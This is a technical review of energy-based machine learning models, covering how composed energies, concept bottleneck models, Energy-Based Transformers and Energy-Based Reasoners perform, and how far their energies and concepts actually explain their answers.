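| Colour | 12.8% | 99.7% |
| Position AND colour | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Position AND NOT colour | 87.2% | 9.6% |
| Colour AND NOT position | 3.3% | 97.1% |

On its own, each energy controls the property in its label and leaves the other roughly to chance, which is good evidence that the labels are right. Adding the two energies lowers accuracy on both properties. The share of pictures with both properties right must lie between 61% and 80%, and the results don't show whether the sum or the sampling causes the remaining errors.

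"NOT" makes a feature less likely but does not exclude it. Negating a colour roughly halved how often it appeared, from 20.1% of pictures to 9.6%. Du and colleagues gave the negated energy a weight of only 0.01. Negating four colours at once worked much better, with the fifth colour appearing in 98.2% of pictures.

The labels become less reliable when a new part is trained alongside old ones. In another experiment, Du and colleagues trained a position energy on purple cubes, froze it, and trained a shape energy with the two added together. They then froze both and trained a colour energy in the same way. The colour energy therefore learns whatever makes the total fit the new pictures, which could include correcting mistakes in the other two.

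*Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes COMET, a system designed to discover concepts instead of relying on people to supply them, as the earlier work did. COMET passes an image through an encoder that produces several short codes. Each code defines an energy over images, and the program runs gradient descent on the sum of these energies, starting from noise. Training adjusts the whole system so that the descent reproduces the original image, without specifying what any code should stand for.

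The researchers named the energies afterwards by looking at where their gradients were strong. They proposed that the energies represented camera position, lighting direction, floor position and lighting intensity in rendered indoor scenes, and hair colour, background lighting, expression and skin colour in photographs of faces. They then swapped single energies between images to see whether only the named property changed. This is the right kind of test for a label because it changes the energy instead of just inspecting it. The swaps mostly worked for faces, but in the indoor scenes, changing the camera position required changing both the "camera" and "floor" energies. In scenes with several objects, the energies did not fully separate lighting from objects, and one recombined image had the wrong lighting.

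COMET also outscored rival methods on three standard measures of disentanglement, the degree to which separate parts of a code track separate properties of a scene. On the mutual information gap, which compares the best and second-best code dimension for each property, it scored 19.6 out of 100, against 13.9 for the next-best method. But Du and colleagues computed these scores after merging all the codes and extracting principal components, which are new axes that mix the old ones. The scores are therefore evidence that the codes together contain information about the properties, but not that each energy holds one property, which is what someone attributing an outcome to "the lighting energy" needs.

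There are at least two reasonable ways to divide up the same image, and the designers' settings also largely decide which one a user sees. The system tends to find global properties such as lighting when it uses long codes. When it uses short codes and is given information about pixel positions, it finds single objects, and its agreement with the true object outlines rises from 0.41 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

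### Is the sum the intended combination?

Suppose one model describes pictures of smiling people and another describes pictures of people with wavy hair. Du, Li and Mordatch multiply the two distributions to get smiling people with wavy hair, but the product counts everything the models have in common twice.

If 90% of all portraits face the camera, whatever the expression or hair, both models give camera-facing portraits 0.9 and the others 0.1. Multiplying the models gives 0.81 and 0.01, so nearly 99% of the combined portraits face the camera. With four such models the figure is above 99.9%, even though facing the camera was not a requirement and no single model causes the increase.

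Dai and Du derive the right formula from Bayes' rule. If c₁, …, c_n are the conditions and E(x) is the energy of an unconditional model, then

E(x | c₁, …, c_n) = E(x) + Σ_i (E(x | c_i) − E(x))

up to a constant. The general knowledge in E(x) now counts once, and the camera-facing share stays at 90%. Each bracket equals −log p(c_i | x) plus a constant, so it works as a classifier that judges only whether the picture meets condition i. This also makes for a better explanation. The plain energy E(x | smiling) can be high because nobody is smiling or because the picture is a blur, whereas the bracket cancels out the blur.

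The formula assumes that the conditions are independent once the picture is known, which holds whenever the picture determines each condition. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) makes the same assumption when it applies AND and NOT to diffusion models. The formula also needs accurate models. For example, the model of smiling people has to be accurate for smiling people with wavy hair, even though its training data may contain few of them.

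This derivation does not apply to energies without a probabilistic meaning, such as COMET's. Their sum is just an objective to minimise, and minimising it gives a compromise when requirements conflict. If one energy is (x − 2)² and another is (x − 4)², the sum is lowest at x = 3, which meets neither requirement. A logical AND of the two requirements would have no solution. Each energy equals 1 at x = 3, so the separate values reveal the conflict, but only to someone who knows that each could have been 0.

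### Does the search find the lowest total?

A small example shows how adding energies can trap a search. Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, take the energy (y² − 1)², which is the square-root energy for x = 1, and add a mild preference for the positive root:

E(y) = (y² − 1)² + α(y − 1)²

Both parts are zero at y = 1, so y = 1 is the best answer. But with α = 0.1 there is a second valley at about −0.95, where the energy is 0.39. Descent in small steps ends there if it starts anywhere below about −0.05. The second part supplies 0.38 of the 0.39, which makes it look as if getting a valid root required giving up the preference for a positive number. It didn't, because y = 1 satisfies both. The numbers in the breakdown are all correct, but the explanation is wrong because the search stopped in the second valley instead of reaching the minimum.

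The second valley exists only while the weight α is below 0.5. With a larger weight, descent reaches 1 from any starting point.

Diffusion models have a subtler version of the problem. Like IRED, they learn slopes at many noise levels and follow them from heavy noise to none. To combine two models, early work added their slopes at every level. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this doesn't sample from the product of the two distributions, because adding noise to a product gives a different result from multiplying two noisy distributions. For example, two bell curves centred on 0, each with variance 1, have a product with variance ½, and adding noise of variance 1 raises that to 1½. If the noise is added first, each curve has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. The two results agree once the noise is gone, but the standard procedure also relies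 on having the right slopes at the noisier levels.

Du and colleagues keep the summed slopes but change the sampler. At each noise level, the program takes several Langevin or similar steps so that the samples settle into the product of the noisy distributions before the noise decreases. They also trained diffusion models that output an explicit energy instead of only its slope. This allows the Metropolis–Hastings correction and the use of OR, which slopes alone can't express. They conclude that the earlier failures came from the sampler, not the model. When a composed image lacked an attribute, it would therefore often have been wrong to blame the part for that attribute.

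### Composed energies for larger puzzles

The same dependence on search appears in puzzles, where answers are easy to check. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* trains an energy on a small piece of a problem, then adds copies of that energy together to cover the whole problem. For the eight-queens puzzle, the training data are the eight rows of a single solved board. The program then applies the trained energy to every row, column and diagonal and minimises the total. For 3-SAT, the paper trains the energy on individual clauses. For graph colouring, where neighbouring points need different colours, it trains the energy on individual pairs of neighbours.

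The method searches with many candidate boards at once. At each step it copies the low-energy candidates, drops the high-energy ones, adds noise and moves each candidate towards lower energy. On a four-queens board, this solved 99 of 100 attempts with eight candidates, while plain Langevin dynamics solved 5 and the usual diffusion procedure solved 12. On eight queens, going from 8 candidates to 1,024 raised the number solved from 9 to 97. The parts of the energy contribute the same rules in all of these runs, so we can't explain why some runs fail by listing the parts.

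Roketlishvili and colleagues instead change the energies being added. They use networks whose energy is convex, which means it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. A sum of convex energies is also convex, so it has no false valleys however many constraints one adds. The program searches over boards with fractions of queens, where every row and column adds up to 1, and rounds the result at the end.

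| Task | Best rival without energies | Composed energies (2025) | Convex energies (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight queens, solved out of 100 | 41 | 97 | 100 |
| 3-SAT with 20 variables, clauses satisfied | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Colouring small random graphs, conflicts | 15.2 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Colouring Paley graphs, conflicts | 91.2 | 34.8 | 1.8 |
| Colouring complete graphs, conflicts | 30.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

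The comparison is a little rough because Roketlishvili and colleagues took the older figures from the 2025 paper, whose public code solved 75 boards rather than 97 when they ran it. The improvement on graphs is large, but a colouring with two conflicts is still invalid. Of every 100 colourings, 29 were fully valid on the small random graphs and 59 on the Paley graphs (a dense, highly regular family).

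Convex energies bring back the averaging problem, as the square-root example shows. If a convex energy is at its lowest at both +1 and −1, it must be equally low everywhere between them, including at 0. In the same way, if two valid boards share the lowest energy, so does the blend of the two, with half a queen in each square where they differ. The program adds a tiny random tilt to break ties, and the score of 100 came from picking the best of 64 starts. Roketlishvili and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the fractional board, not the rounded one.

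The result is still easier to explain when the total energy has no local minima above its lowest value. A search that runs to the end then always reaches the lowest energy, and the starting point affects the result only through ties and rounding.

In the 2025 experiments on 3-SAT, energies trained only on single clauses solved 57 of 100 problems when added together, and further training of the sum on complete solutions raised that to 91. The paper explains that a sum of slightly inaccurate energies can give a wrong answer lower energy than a right one, and that the extra training corrects this. But the extra training also changes the network that all the parts share, so an energy that began as a model of one clause may now also compensate for errors elsewhere. Someone would have to test the parts again on single clauses before trusting their labels.

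The same paper displays the energy of each constraint separately. On a wrongly coloured graph, the two edges whose ends share a colour have higher energy than the others. Composition therefore helps explain a wrong answer by showing exactly where it fails. A few lines of code can also find edges with matching colours, so such a map would be more useful where no exact check exists, as in crosswords, where whether a word fits its clue is a matter of judgement. On crosswords, the composed model filled in 80.4% of letters correctly but only 50.5% of words, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for a language model using a tree-search method from 2023.

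### How ordinary conditional models combine conditions

The usual way to meet several conditions is to train one network that takes all of them as input. Du, Li and Mordatch compared this with adding energies, using pictures of spheres. In the training pictures, small and medium spheres appeared only in one corner of the scene, and all the spheres elsewhere were large. The researchers trained one energy on position and another on size, then fine-tuned the sum. The single network had the same architecture and number of parameters but took position and size together. When the corner covered 10% of the scene, the summed model was better at placing small spheres where none had appeared in training. Both models did badly when the corner covered 1% of the scene and well when it covered 100%. They also had different training objectives, so adding energies may not account for the whole difference.

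The advantage on unseen combinations is understandable, because four attributes of ten values each give 10,000 combinations but only 40 single conditions to learn. Adding parts one at a time also avoids overwriting old ones. In the experiment with purple cubes, position accuracy fell only from 90% to 78% after the shape and colour energies were added, while a conventional image generator trained on the same data in sequence dropped from 94% to 12%. The conventional generator learned colour far better, though, with 98% accuracy against 52%.

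A single network can represent how conditions interact, but a sum of separate energies can't. Adding the energies for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" doesn't specify which object is red. A network that takes the whole phrase "a red cube and a blue sphere" as input at least has the information it needs to get this right.

The line between the two approaches is also blurred. Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a prompt y by sampling from the energy

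(1 + w) E(x | y) − w E(x)

where w is a weight that the user can set. Dai and Du point out that this is a composition with a negated part. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* treats it as the special case of AND with one condition. So ordinary generators already add and subtract energies, and nobody regards them as explained on that account, because the prompt enters as a single block and the network combines its words internally.

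Users of a single network can test what a condition such as "smiling" does by deleting it from the prompt, running the model again with the same random numbers and comparing the pictures. With a composed model, they can also read off each part's energy for one picture without running anything again. These energies add up to the total in any order, whereas in a single network the effect of deleting "smiling" may depend on whether "wavy hair" is still in the prompt. But the composed model's energies add up this way because it leaves out interactions between conditions. Where those interactions matter, its pictures are less accurate, even though each part's contribution is still clear.

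## Energies over human-named concepts

In the composed models above, people name whole energies, and the names may not describe them accurately. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead has variables for named attributes, called concepts. A network first predicts the concepts in a picture, such as "yellow belly" or "curved bill", and then predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, from those concepts alone. A user can read the predicted concepts as the reasons for the answer, and can correct a wrong one to see whether the answer changes.

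The usual test dataset is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators recorded 312 attributes for each photograph, and Koh and colleagues reduced these attributes to 112 concepts.

### Missing links and leaks

The original design predicts each concept separately. If a user changes "yellow breast" from no to yes, the prediction for "yellow belly" does not change, even though birds that have one often have the other. The user may therefore have to correct related concepts one by one.

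Information can also leak past the concept labels. The network usually passes on a score between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no, and the exact score can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because this helps it to predict "male". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

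I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the class, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Some designs let extra information through on purpose. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a vector rather than a single number, and other models add a direct connection from the image to the class. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. But the concepts explain less of the class prediction as it depends more on information outside them.

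### Three energies and one search

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the chain from image to concepts to class with an energy over all three. Their model, ECBM, adds three neural networks:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

Here x is the image, c is the list of concepts and y is the class. The class energy measures how well the image fits a species. The concept energy is a sum with one term per concept. The global energy measures how well all the concepts fit together and fit the species. Unlike the cost tables in CRAM, these networks have no terms that a person can read as rules, so any explanation has to come from the named variables.

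The first two energies are in effect ordinary classifiers, and they are easy to train by maximum likelihood because their partition functions have only 200 terms for the species and two for each concept. The global energy's partition function has a term for every combination of concepts and species, about 10³⁶ in all, so the training program uses a sample of them. It also flips some of the concepts in some training examples to make the global energy less sensitive to mistakes.

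To make a prediction, the program uses gradient descent to search for the concepts and class with the lowest total energy. It lets each concept take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, then rounds the result. The networks are trained only on concepts that are exactly 0 or 1, so training does not determine the energy at values in between. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the search finds the lowest energy, or whether different starting points lead to the same answer.

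A made-up case with one concept and two species shows what the global energy adds.

| Species | Belly | Class energy | Concept energy | Global energy | Total | Total with global × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white warbler | Yellow | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Kentucky warbler | Yellow | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Black-and-white warbler | Not yellow | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
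| Kentucky warbler | Not yellow | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.71 |

The class energy alone slightly favours the black-and-white warbler. With equal weights, the yellow belly shifts the total in favour of the Kentucky warbler. If a user corrects the belly to "not yellow", only the last two rows remain, and the answer changes to the black-and-white warbler. ECBM is meant to spread corrections to other concepts in the same way, by searching again with the corrected value fixed.

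In the last column, the global energy has a weight of 0.01, so the answer is the black-and-white warbler whatever the belly looks like. Xu and colleagues use this weight for prediction, with a weight of 1 for each of the other two energies. The belly would matter if the global energies were about a hundred times larger than in this example, so only experiments can show how much the concepts affect the class in practice.

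### Probabilities as explanations

ECBM also offers conditional probabilities, such as how likely a black crown is in a Kentucky warbler, or in a Kentucky warbler with a black bill. Xu and colleagues derive them from Bayes' rule:

p(c | y) = Σ_x p(y | c) p(c | x) p(x) / p(y), where p(c | x) = Π_k p(c_k | x)

The sum runs over images. Adding up p(c | y) over all the other concepts gives the probability of one concept in a species, and dividing a joint probability by a single one brings in a second concept:

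p(c_k | c_j, y) = p(c_k, c_j | y) / p(c_j | y)

Averaging over species, in the numerator and the denominator separately, gives p(c_k | c_j), the link between two concepts in general.

Suppose the model gives "black crown" an average probability of 0.4 over all images. Suppose also that it gives "Kentucky warbler" a probability of 0.5 when the crown is black and 0.1 when it isn't. The overall probability of the species is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability that a Kentucky warbler has a black crown is (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.26, or about 0.77.

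This derivation needs only a concept predictor, p(c_k | x), and a class predictor, p(y | c), and an ordinary concept bottleneck has both. Xu and colleagues write that earlier models can't provide the more complex of these probabilities. But their appendix plots, for both an ordinary bottleneck and a CEM, the probability of one concept given another concept and the species.

The derivation also describes a different model from the one that makes the predictions. It treats the concepts as independent given the image, an assumption ECBM was designed to remove, and assumes the class depends on the image only through the concepts. But ECBM's search also uses the class energy, which links image and class directly. The prediction may therefore depend on a direct link that these probabilities leave out.

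The published formulas also mistakenly replace p(c_k | x) with exp(−E_concept(x, c_k)), leaving out the partition function as if it were constant. The partition function differs from image to image, so it does not cancel in a sum over images. Lowering both energies of one concept by 1 for a single photograph changes no prediction, but makes that photograph count 2.7 times as much in the sum. In the experiments, the program used outputs of 0 or 1, which probably avoids the problem and brings the results close to a count of how often predicted concepts occur together.

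### Accuracy on birds, faces and animals

Xu and colleagues tested ECBM on CUB, on CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of faces, with eight concepts and 256 classes) and on AWA2 (37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts). The "all concepts" score is the share of photographs for which a model predicted every concept correctly.

| Data | Model | Single concepts | All concepts | Class |
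|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Concept bottleneck | 96.4% | 36.4% | 75.9% |
| | CEM | 96.5% | 39.6% | 79.6% |
| | ECBM | 97.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| | Ordinary network | – | – | 82.6% |
| Faces | Concept bottleneck | 83.7% | 38.1% | 24.6% |
| | CEM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 33.0% |
| | ECBM | 87.6% | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| | Ordinary network | – | – | 29.1% |
| Animals | Concept bottleneck | 97.9% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
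| | CEM | 97.8% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| | ECBM | 97.9% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| | Ordinary network | – | – | 92.9% |

ECBM's class accuracy is slightly higher than that of the other concept models. On bird photographs with altered backgrounds, it scored 58.4%, against 51.8% for the best ordinary bottleneck, as reported in the 2020 paper. The rise from 39.6% to 71.3% on birds matters more for explanation than these gains in class accuracy, because a user who sees the concepts is much more likely to see a fully correct list. Xu and colleagues attribute this rise to the links between concepts that ECBM has learned.

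Their sensitivity test casts doubt on that explanation. They varied the weight of the global energy, the only one that links concepts to each other, from 0.0001 to 1. ECBM got every concept right on 71.3% of bird photographs at the default weight of 0.01, and on about 68% at every other setting. It therefore still beat CEM by 28 points with the global energy practically switched off, so most of the gain must come from training rather than from the joint search. Changing either of the other two weights, in either direction, also lowered the figure to 68%. Such a uniform drop is hard to explain, and the default figures may come from a different training run.

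The test also shows that the concepts contribute little to the class prediction. When the global energy had the same weight as the others, class accuracy fell to 75.6% on birds and from 34.3% to 16.6% on faces. A version with the class energy and no concepts identified 82.5% of the birds, more than the full model. The concepts did help on faces, where the class energy alone scored 26.5%, compared with 34.3% for the full model.

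### Do the concepts describe the photograph?

In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote within that species. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all 112 concepts right, even if the bird's belly isn't visible. If ECBM's errors on single concepts were independent, it would get every concept right for about 5% of photographs. It does so for 71.3%, so its errors must be concentrated in a minority of photographs, as one would expect if its concept predictions mostly depend on which species it recognises.

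Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the shared labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two sets agree for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. For instance, some shared labels describe legs that the photograph doesn't show, and the majority vote hides differences between males and females. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would score around 82% on the shared labels, well below the 96% or 97% of the published models. The annotators also made mistakes, so the per-photograph labels aren't a perfect standard either.

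In another test, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from each photograph's true concept labels, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Concept models that score above 70% must therefore be using other information. Some of it may be legitimate detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But when the researchers restricted a model to small patches of each photograph, it often used the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wing and tail. When they hid the relevant part of the bird from a CEM, its concept scores barely changed. They did not test ECBM, but it learned from the same kind of labels, so there is little reason to assume that its "yellow belly" concept depends on the bird's belly.

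The shared labels also undermine the evidence for the conditional probabilities. Xu and colleagues report average errors of 0.0017 to 0.0096 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this dataset, however, the true probability of a concept given the species is always 0 or 1, and learning a second concept can't change it. For example, the probability that a Kentucky warbler has a black crown is the same whether or not we know that its bill is black. The general links between concepts are less trivial, but they too reflect which species are in the dataset rather than how features vary among individual birds.

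### What happens after a correction

When Xu and colleagues supplied the right values for some concepts, ECBM predicted the full set of concepts more accurately than the other models did, regardless of how many were corrected. This is the best evidence that corrections spread to other concepts. After corrections, however, ECBM predicted classes less accurately than an ordinary bottleneck model and a CEM trained with random corrections. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strict bottlenecks of those two models, in which a few right concepts make a big difference. That may be true of the ordinary bottleneck model, but a CEM passes whole vectors to its class predictor, so its training with random corrections is a more likely reason.

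*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) independently tested ECBM on generated pictures of two types of robot, which differ in body parts such as the shape of the feet. The test followed ECBM's published code but used a smaller image network. In this setup, ECBM predicts the type from the image until somebody corrects a concept. It then predicts from the concepts, with weights of 0 for the class and concept energies. The table shows accuracy after perfect corrections. An ordinary network scored 88%.

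| Concepts available | Model | None corrected | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 that determine the type | Concept bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| | ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| 12, with some foot shapes missing | Concept bottleneck | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| | ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

Correcting one concept to its true value raised the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy by six or seven points but slightly lowered ECBM's. Skirzyński and colleagues then "corrected" concepts to the values that the models had already predicted. This changed nothing for the ordinary bottleneck with the seven concepts, but it lowered ECBM's accuracy on the robots concerned by 11.2 points. A user who confirmed that the model was right about the feet could therefore change its answer, and would naturally conclude that the feet were the reason,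 when the real cause was the switch from one way of computing the answer to another.

ECBM was about eight points more accurate when trained without any concepts than when trained with the incomplete set. Learning those concepts seems to have made its encoding of the image less useful for telling the types apart.

ECBM also scored almost zero on two published measures of leakage, which would normally be a good sign. These measures detect extra information in the concept predictions, and ECBM has little there because, before any correction, it doesn't use those predictions to choose the class. Xu and colleagues had inferred low leakage from a different result, the rise in accuracy of a "hard" version as they trained it with more groups of concepts. By the same standard, the full model has a very large leak, because its class energy scores 82.5% without any concepts.

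*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) suggests a better check, which is to give the model wrong corrections as well as right ones. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both. For ECBM, the check would also have to use the same weights before and after the correction.

### Spreading corrections without an energy

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a feed-forward model that spreads corrections. Its network predicts a mean μ for each concept's score and a matrix Σ of covariances, which describe how the scores vary together. If a user's correction moves the score of concept i from μ_i to η_i, the mean of concept j becomes

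μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii)(η_i − μ_i)

If "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" have a correlation of 0.8 and the same variance, raising the score for "yellow breast" by 2 raises the score for "yellow belly" by 1.6. The predicted class then depends only on the concepts, which the model rounds to 0 or 1 to limit leakage. The model runs a small optimisation to decide how far a correction should move a score, but it needs no search to make a prediction.

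On birds, the model predicted 69.9% of species correctly before any correction, about the same as a CEM in the same experiment (69.6%), and took no longer. Its accuracy then rose faster than that of its rivals over the first few corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not test ECBM, and their figures aren't comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, in whose setup the same kind of CEM scores ten points higher. ECBM's global energy could in principle represent more complicated links between concepts than a covariance, which can only describe a linear link between two. But one version of the feed-forward model has a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which a person can look at.

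Later feed-forward designs make the links between concepts more explicit. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns a graph of related concepts and argues that dependencies are harder to see inside an energy, as in ECBM. *ReCBM* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that occur together, imply each other or exclude each other. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead addresses leakage by penalising surplus information in the concepts, and reports that accuracy rises with every group of concepts a user corrects.

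### Do concepts help people?

Xu and colleagues did no user study, so their claim that ECBM explains more rests on the accuracy of its concepts and probabilities. Studies of concept bottlenecks in general give little reason to assume that people would benefit. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants who could see and correct concepts classified items hardly more accurately than those who saw only the model's answer. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 9% of the others, but they classified items correctly in 82% of the cases where they made a correction and 83% of those where they made none.

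*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that making corrections led people to agree with the model more often. Experts who made corrections were also more accurate than those who didn't. Among lay people, the extra agreement improved accuracy only for those who worked with the less accurate model. The paper also warns that corrections can lead people to trust a model too much.

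## What the energy value and the descent path reveal about an answer

Users need to be able to tell when an answer is likely to be wrong so that they don't trust a model too much. An energy-based model gives them the final energy, which might show how good the answer is, and the descent path, which might show how the program arrived at it. The energy could be a reliable guide to quality without explaining how the program reached the answer, and the path could show every step and still end in a wrong answer.

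### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* applies the same kind of training as IREM to transformers, mostly on text. The candidate answer ŷ is a probability distribution over the next token and starts out random. The transformer takes the preceding text x and the candidate and outputs an energy. The program then adjusts the candidate by gradient descent to lower its energy. After two or three steps, it compares the result with the actual next token, using the same loss as an ordinary language model, and differentiates back through the steps to adjust the transformer's parameters. Longer descents made training unstable.

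After training, the program can take more steps than it did during training. It can also run several descents for the same token and keep the candidate with the lowest energy. To prepare the model for this, the researchers added noise to the training descents, randomly varied the step size and the number of steps, and used a replay buffer, which simulates longer descents. They then left out one technique at a time. The table shows how much the extra computation reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a bracket-matching test.

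| Training | More steps | More steps and choice by energy |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |

With all the measures in place, choosing by energy more than doubles the improvement, so the energy helps rank candidates for the same token. How much it helps depends on the training. With a fixed step size, there is almost no gain. Without noise, choosing by energy adds nothing to the effect of longer descent, probably because the descents all end in much the same place. The gain from choosing among five candidates also grew with more training data, from 4–8% to 10–14% over the course of training.

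The largest improvement from extra computation was 29%. A standard transformer can't improve its prediction of a single token by running for longer. Large language models can use extra computation by writing out their reasoning first, but the models in the paper were too small to benefit from that.

The paper reports that Energy-Based Transformers improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as the researchers scaled up training. The models had at most 800 million parameters, and no training run used more than 10²¹ operations, or about 1,300 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The paper predicts that Energy-Based Transformers would be better than standard ones at the size of today's large models, but nobody has tested this. In one comparison with identical training setups, the energy-based model was slightly worse on the training text (a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4) but better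 on three of four other datasets. Energy-Based Transformers also need more computation than standard ones for both training and prediction.

In *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026) give an independent indication of how long descent takes. They trained their own 191-million-parameter Energy-Based Transformer and compared it with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. On multiple-choice science questions, their model took 0.35 seconds per question with one descent step and 3.07 seconds with ten, while GPT-2 took 0.07 seconds.

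The extra steps did not make their model more accurate. On 100 easy questions, it got 52% right with one step, 55% with two, 53% with four, 51% with eight and 55% with ten. On 500 harder ones, it got between 25.6% and 27.2% right, where guessing would score 25%. Longer descent can also make an answer worse. The model answered 60 of the easy questions correctly in at least one of the five settings, but only 55 with ten steps, so on five questions it got the right answer with fewer steps and a wrong one with ten. This is one small model and one set of questions, so it doesn't refute the larger study.

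### Energy as a measure of difficulty

The energy can serve as a measure of confidence only if its values are comparable across inputs, which isn't necessary for choosing among candidates for one token.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* gives evidence for this stronger claim. In two example sentences, easy tokens such as "the", "but" and the full stop have low energies, while harder ones such as "fox" and "problem" have higher energies that do not settle as the descent continues. In an example video, the energy is high while the frame is mostly empty, falls when someone places a blue garment in view, and rises again when the garment disappears. The paper concludes that the model learned to represent its uncertainty without any training signal for it.

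The training method gives no reason to expect energies to track difficulty. The loss depends only on where the descent ends, so adding any function of the input alone to the energy changes neither the loss nor the probabilities. A model could have its highest energies on the easiest tokens and still be optimal. Energies may track difficulty anyway, as a by-product of the architecture, but showing this would require measurements on a large sample. The paper says that energies "correlate strongly" with difficulty and refers to the sentences and the video. The video also fits a simpler explanation, that the energy is lower when there is a large object in the frame.

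An ordinary language model already has a standard measure of confidence for text, the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and these probabilities are comparable from one token to the next. An Energy-Based Transformer also outputs a probability distribution over tokens, so a useful experiment would check whether its energy predicts errors better than this distribution does. The paper acknowledges that language models can express uncertainty through token probabilities. Its case for energy as a measure of uncertainty is stronger for images and video, where a standard network that outputs a single predicted frame has no equivalent.

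Energies from different models can't be compared directly because their units are arbitrary, according to the 2006 tutorial. Malloy and colleagues cite it for the opposite claim, that arbitrary units make energies directly comparable. Their program mostly avoids the problem by turning the energies of the possible answers to each question into probabilities, which cancels any constant that the answers share. It uses these probabilities, and its memory of 20 earlier questions, to decide how many steps to take. This raised accuracy to 58% on the easy questions and 29.4% on the harder ones. However, Malloy and colleagues chose the program's settings from 450 options using the same questions, so the improvement may be partly luck.

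### Energy-Based Reasoners

The Energy-Based Reasoner uses its energy to improve an answer, decide when to stop and choose among several attempts. Its hidden state for a Sudoku has 256 numbers for each square.

1. Fill the hidden state with random noise.
2. Take descent steps on the energy in blocks of 21, adding a little noise before each step and rescaling the state afterwards to keep it at a fixed size.
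3. Stop once the gradient is smaller than 0.2, or after 64 blocks.
4. Decode the hidden state into digits.
5. If there have been several runs, keep the answer whose final state has the lowest energy.

On the 422,786 test puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme, a single run solved 99.4%, and the lowest-energy answer from five runs was right 99.9% of the time. Choosing by energy made a larger difference when the search was shorter. After eight blocks, one run solved 92.0% of puzzles, the best of three by energy solved 98.2%, and the best of eight solved 99.6%. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the answer whose state had settled most completely, but this worked less well than choosing by energy. Choosing by energy solved almost as many puzzles as always picking a right answer when at least one run had found it.

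This is good evidence that, for a given Sudoku, lower-energy answers are more likely to be right. As with Energy-Based Transformers, the loss does not directly require this pattern. A plausible explanation is that noise knocks a search out of a shallow valley more easily than out of a deep one, so training the search to end at right answers also deepens the valleys around them.

Choosing by energy helped much less elsewhere. On Maze-Hard, where the program has to find a shortest route, keeping the lowest-energy answer from five runs raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.3%. (If every shortest route counts as correct, not just the one labelled in the test, the figures are 94.1% and 94.8%.) When Hoover and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of model themselves, choosing by energy sometimes made the results worse. On graphs with eight points, single runs produced no conflicts, but keeping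 the lowest-energy colouring from 20 runs produced an average of 2.7 conflicts across the test set. The spread suggests that they all came from one of the three trained models. In that model, some wrong colourings must have had lower energy than right ones, and 20 runs gave the program more chances to find them.

### Why wrong runs keep moving

Chen and colleagues plotted the energy, the gradient and the size of each change during descent. Runs that ended with a right answer reached low energy and almost stopped changing, while runs that ended with a wrong answer had higher energy and larger gradients, and kept changing.

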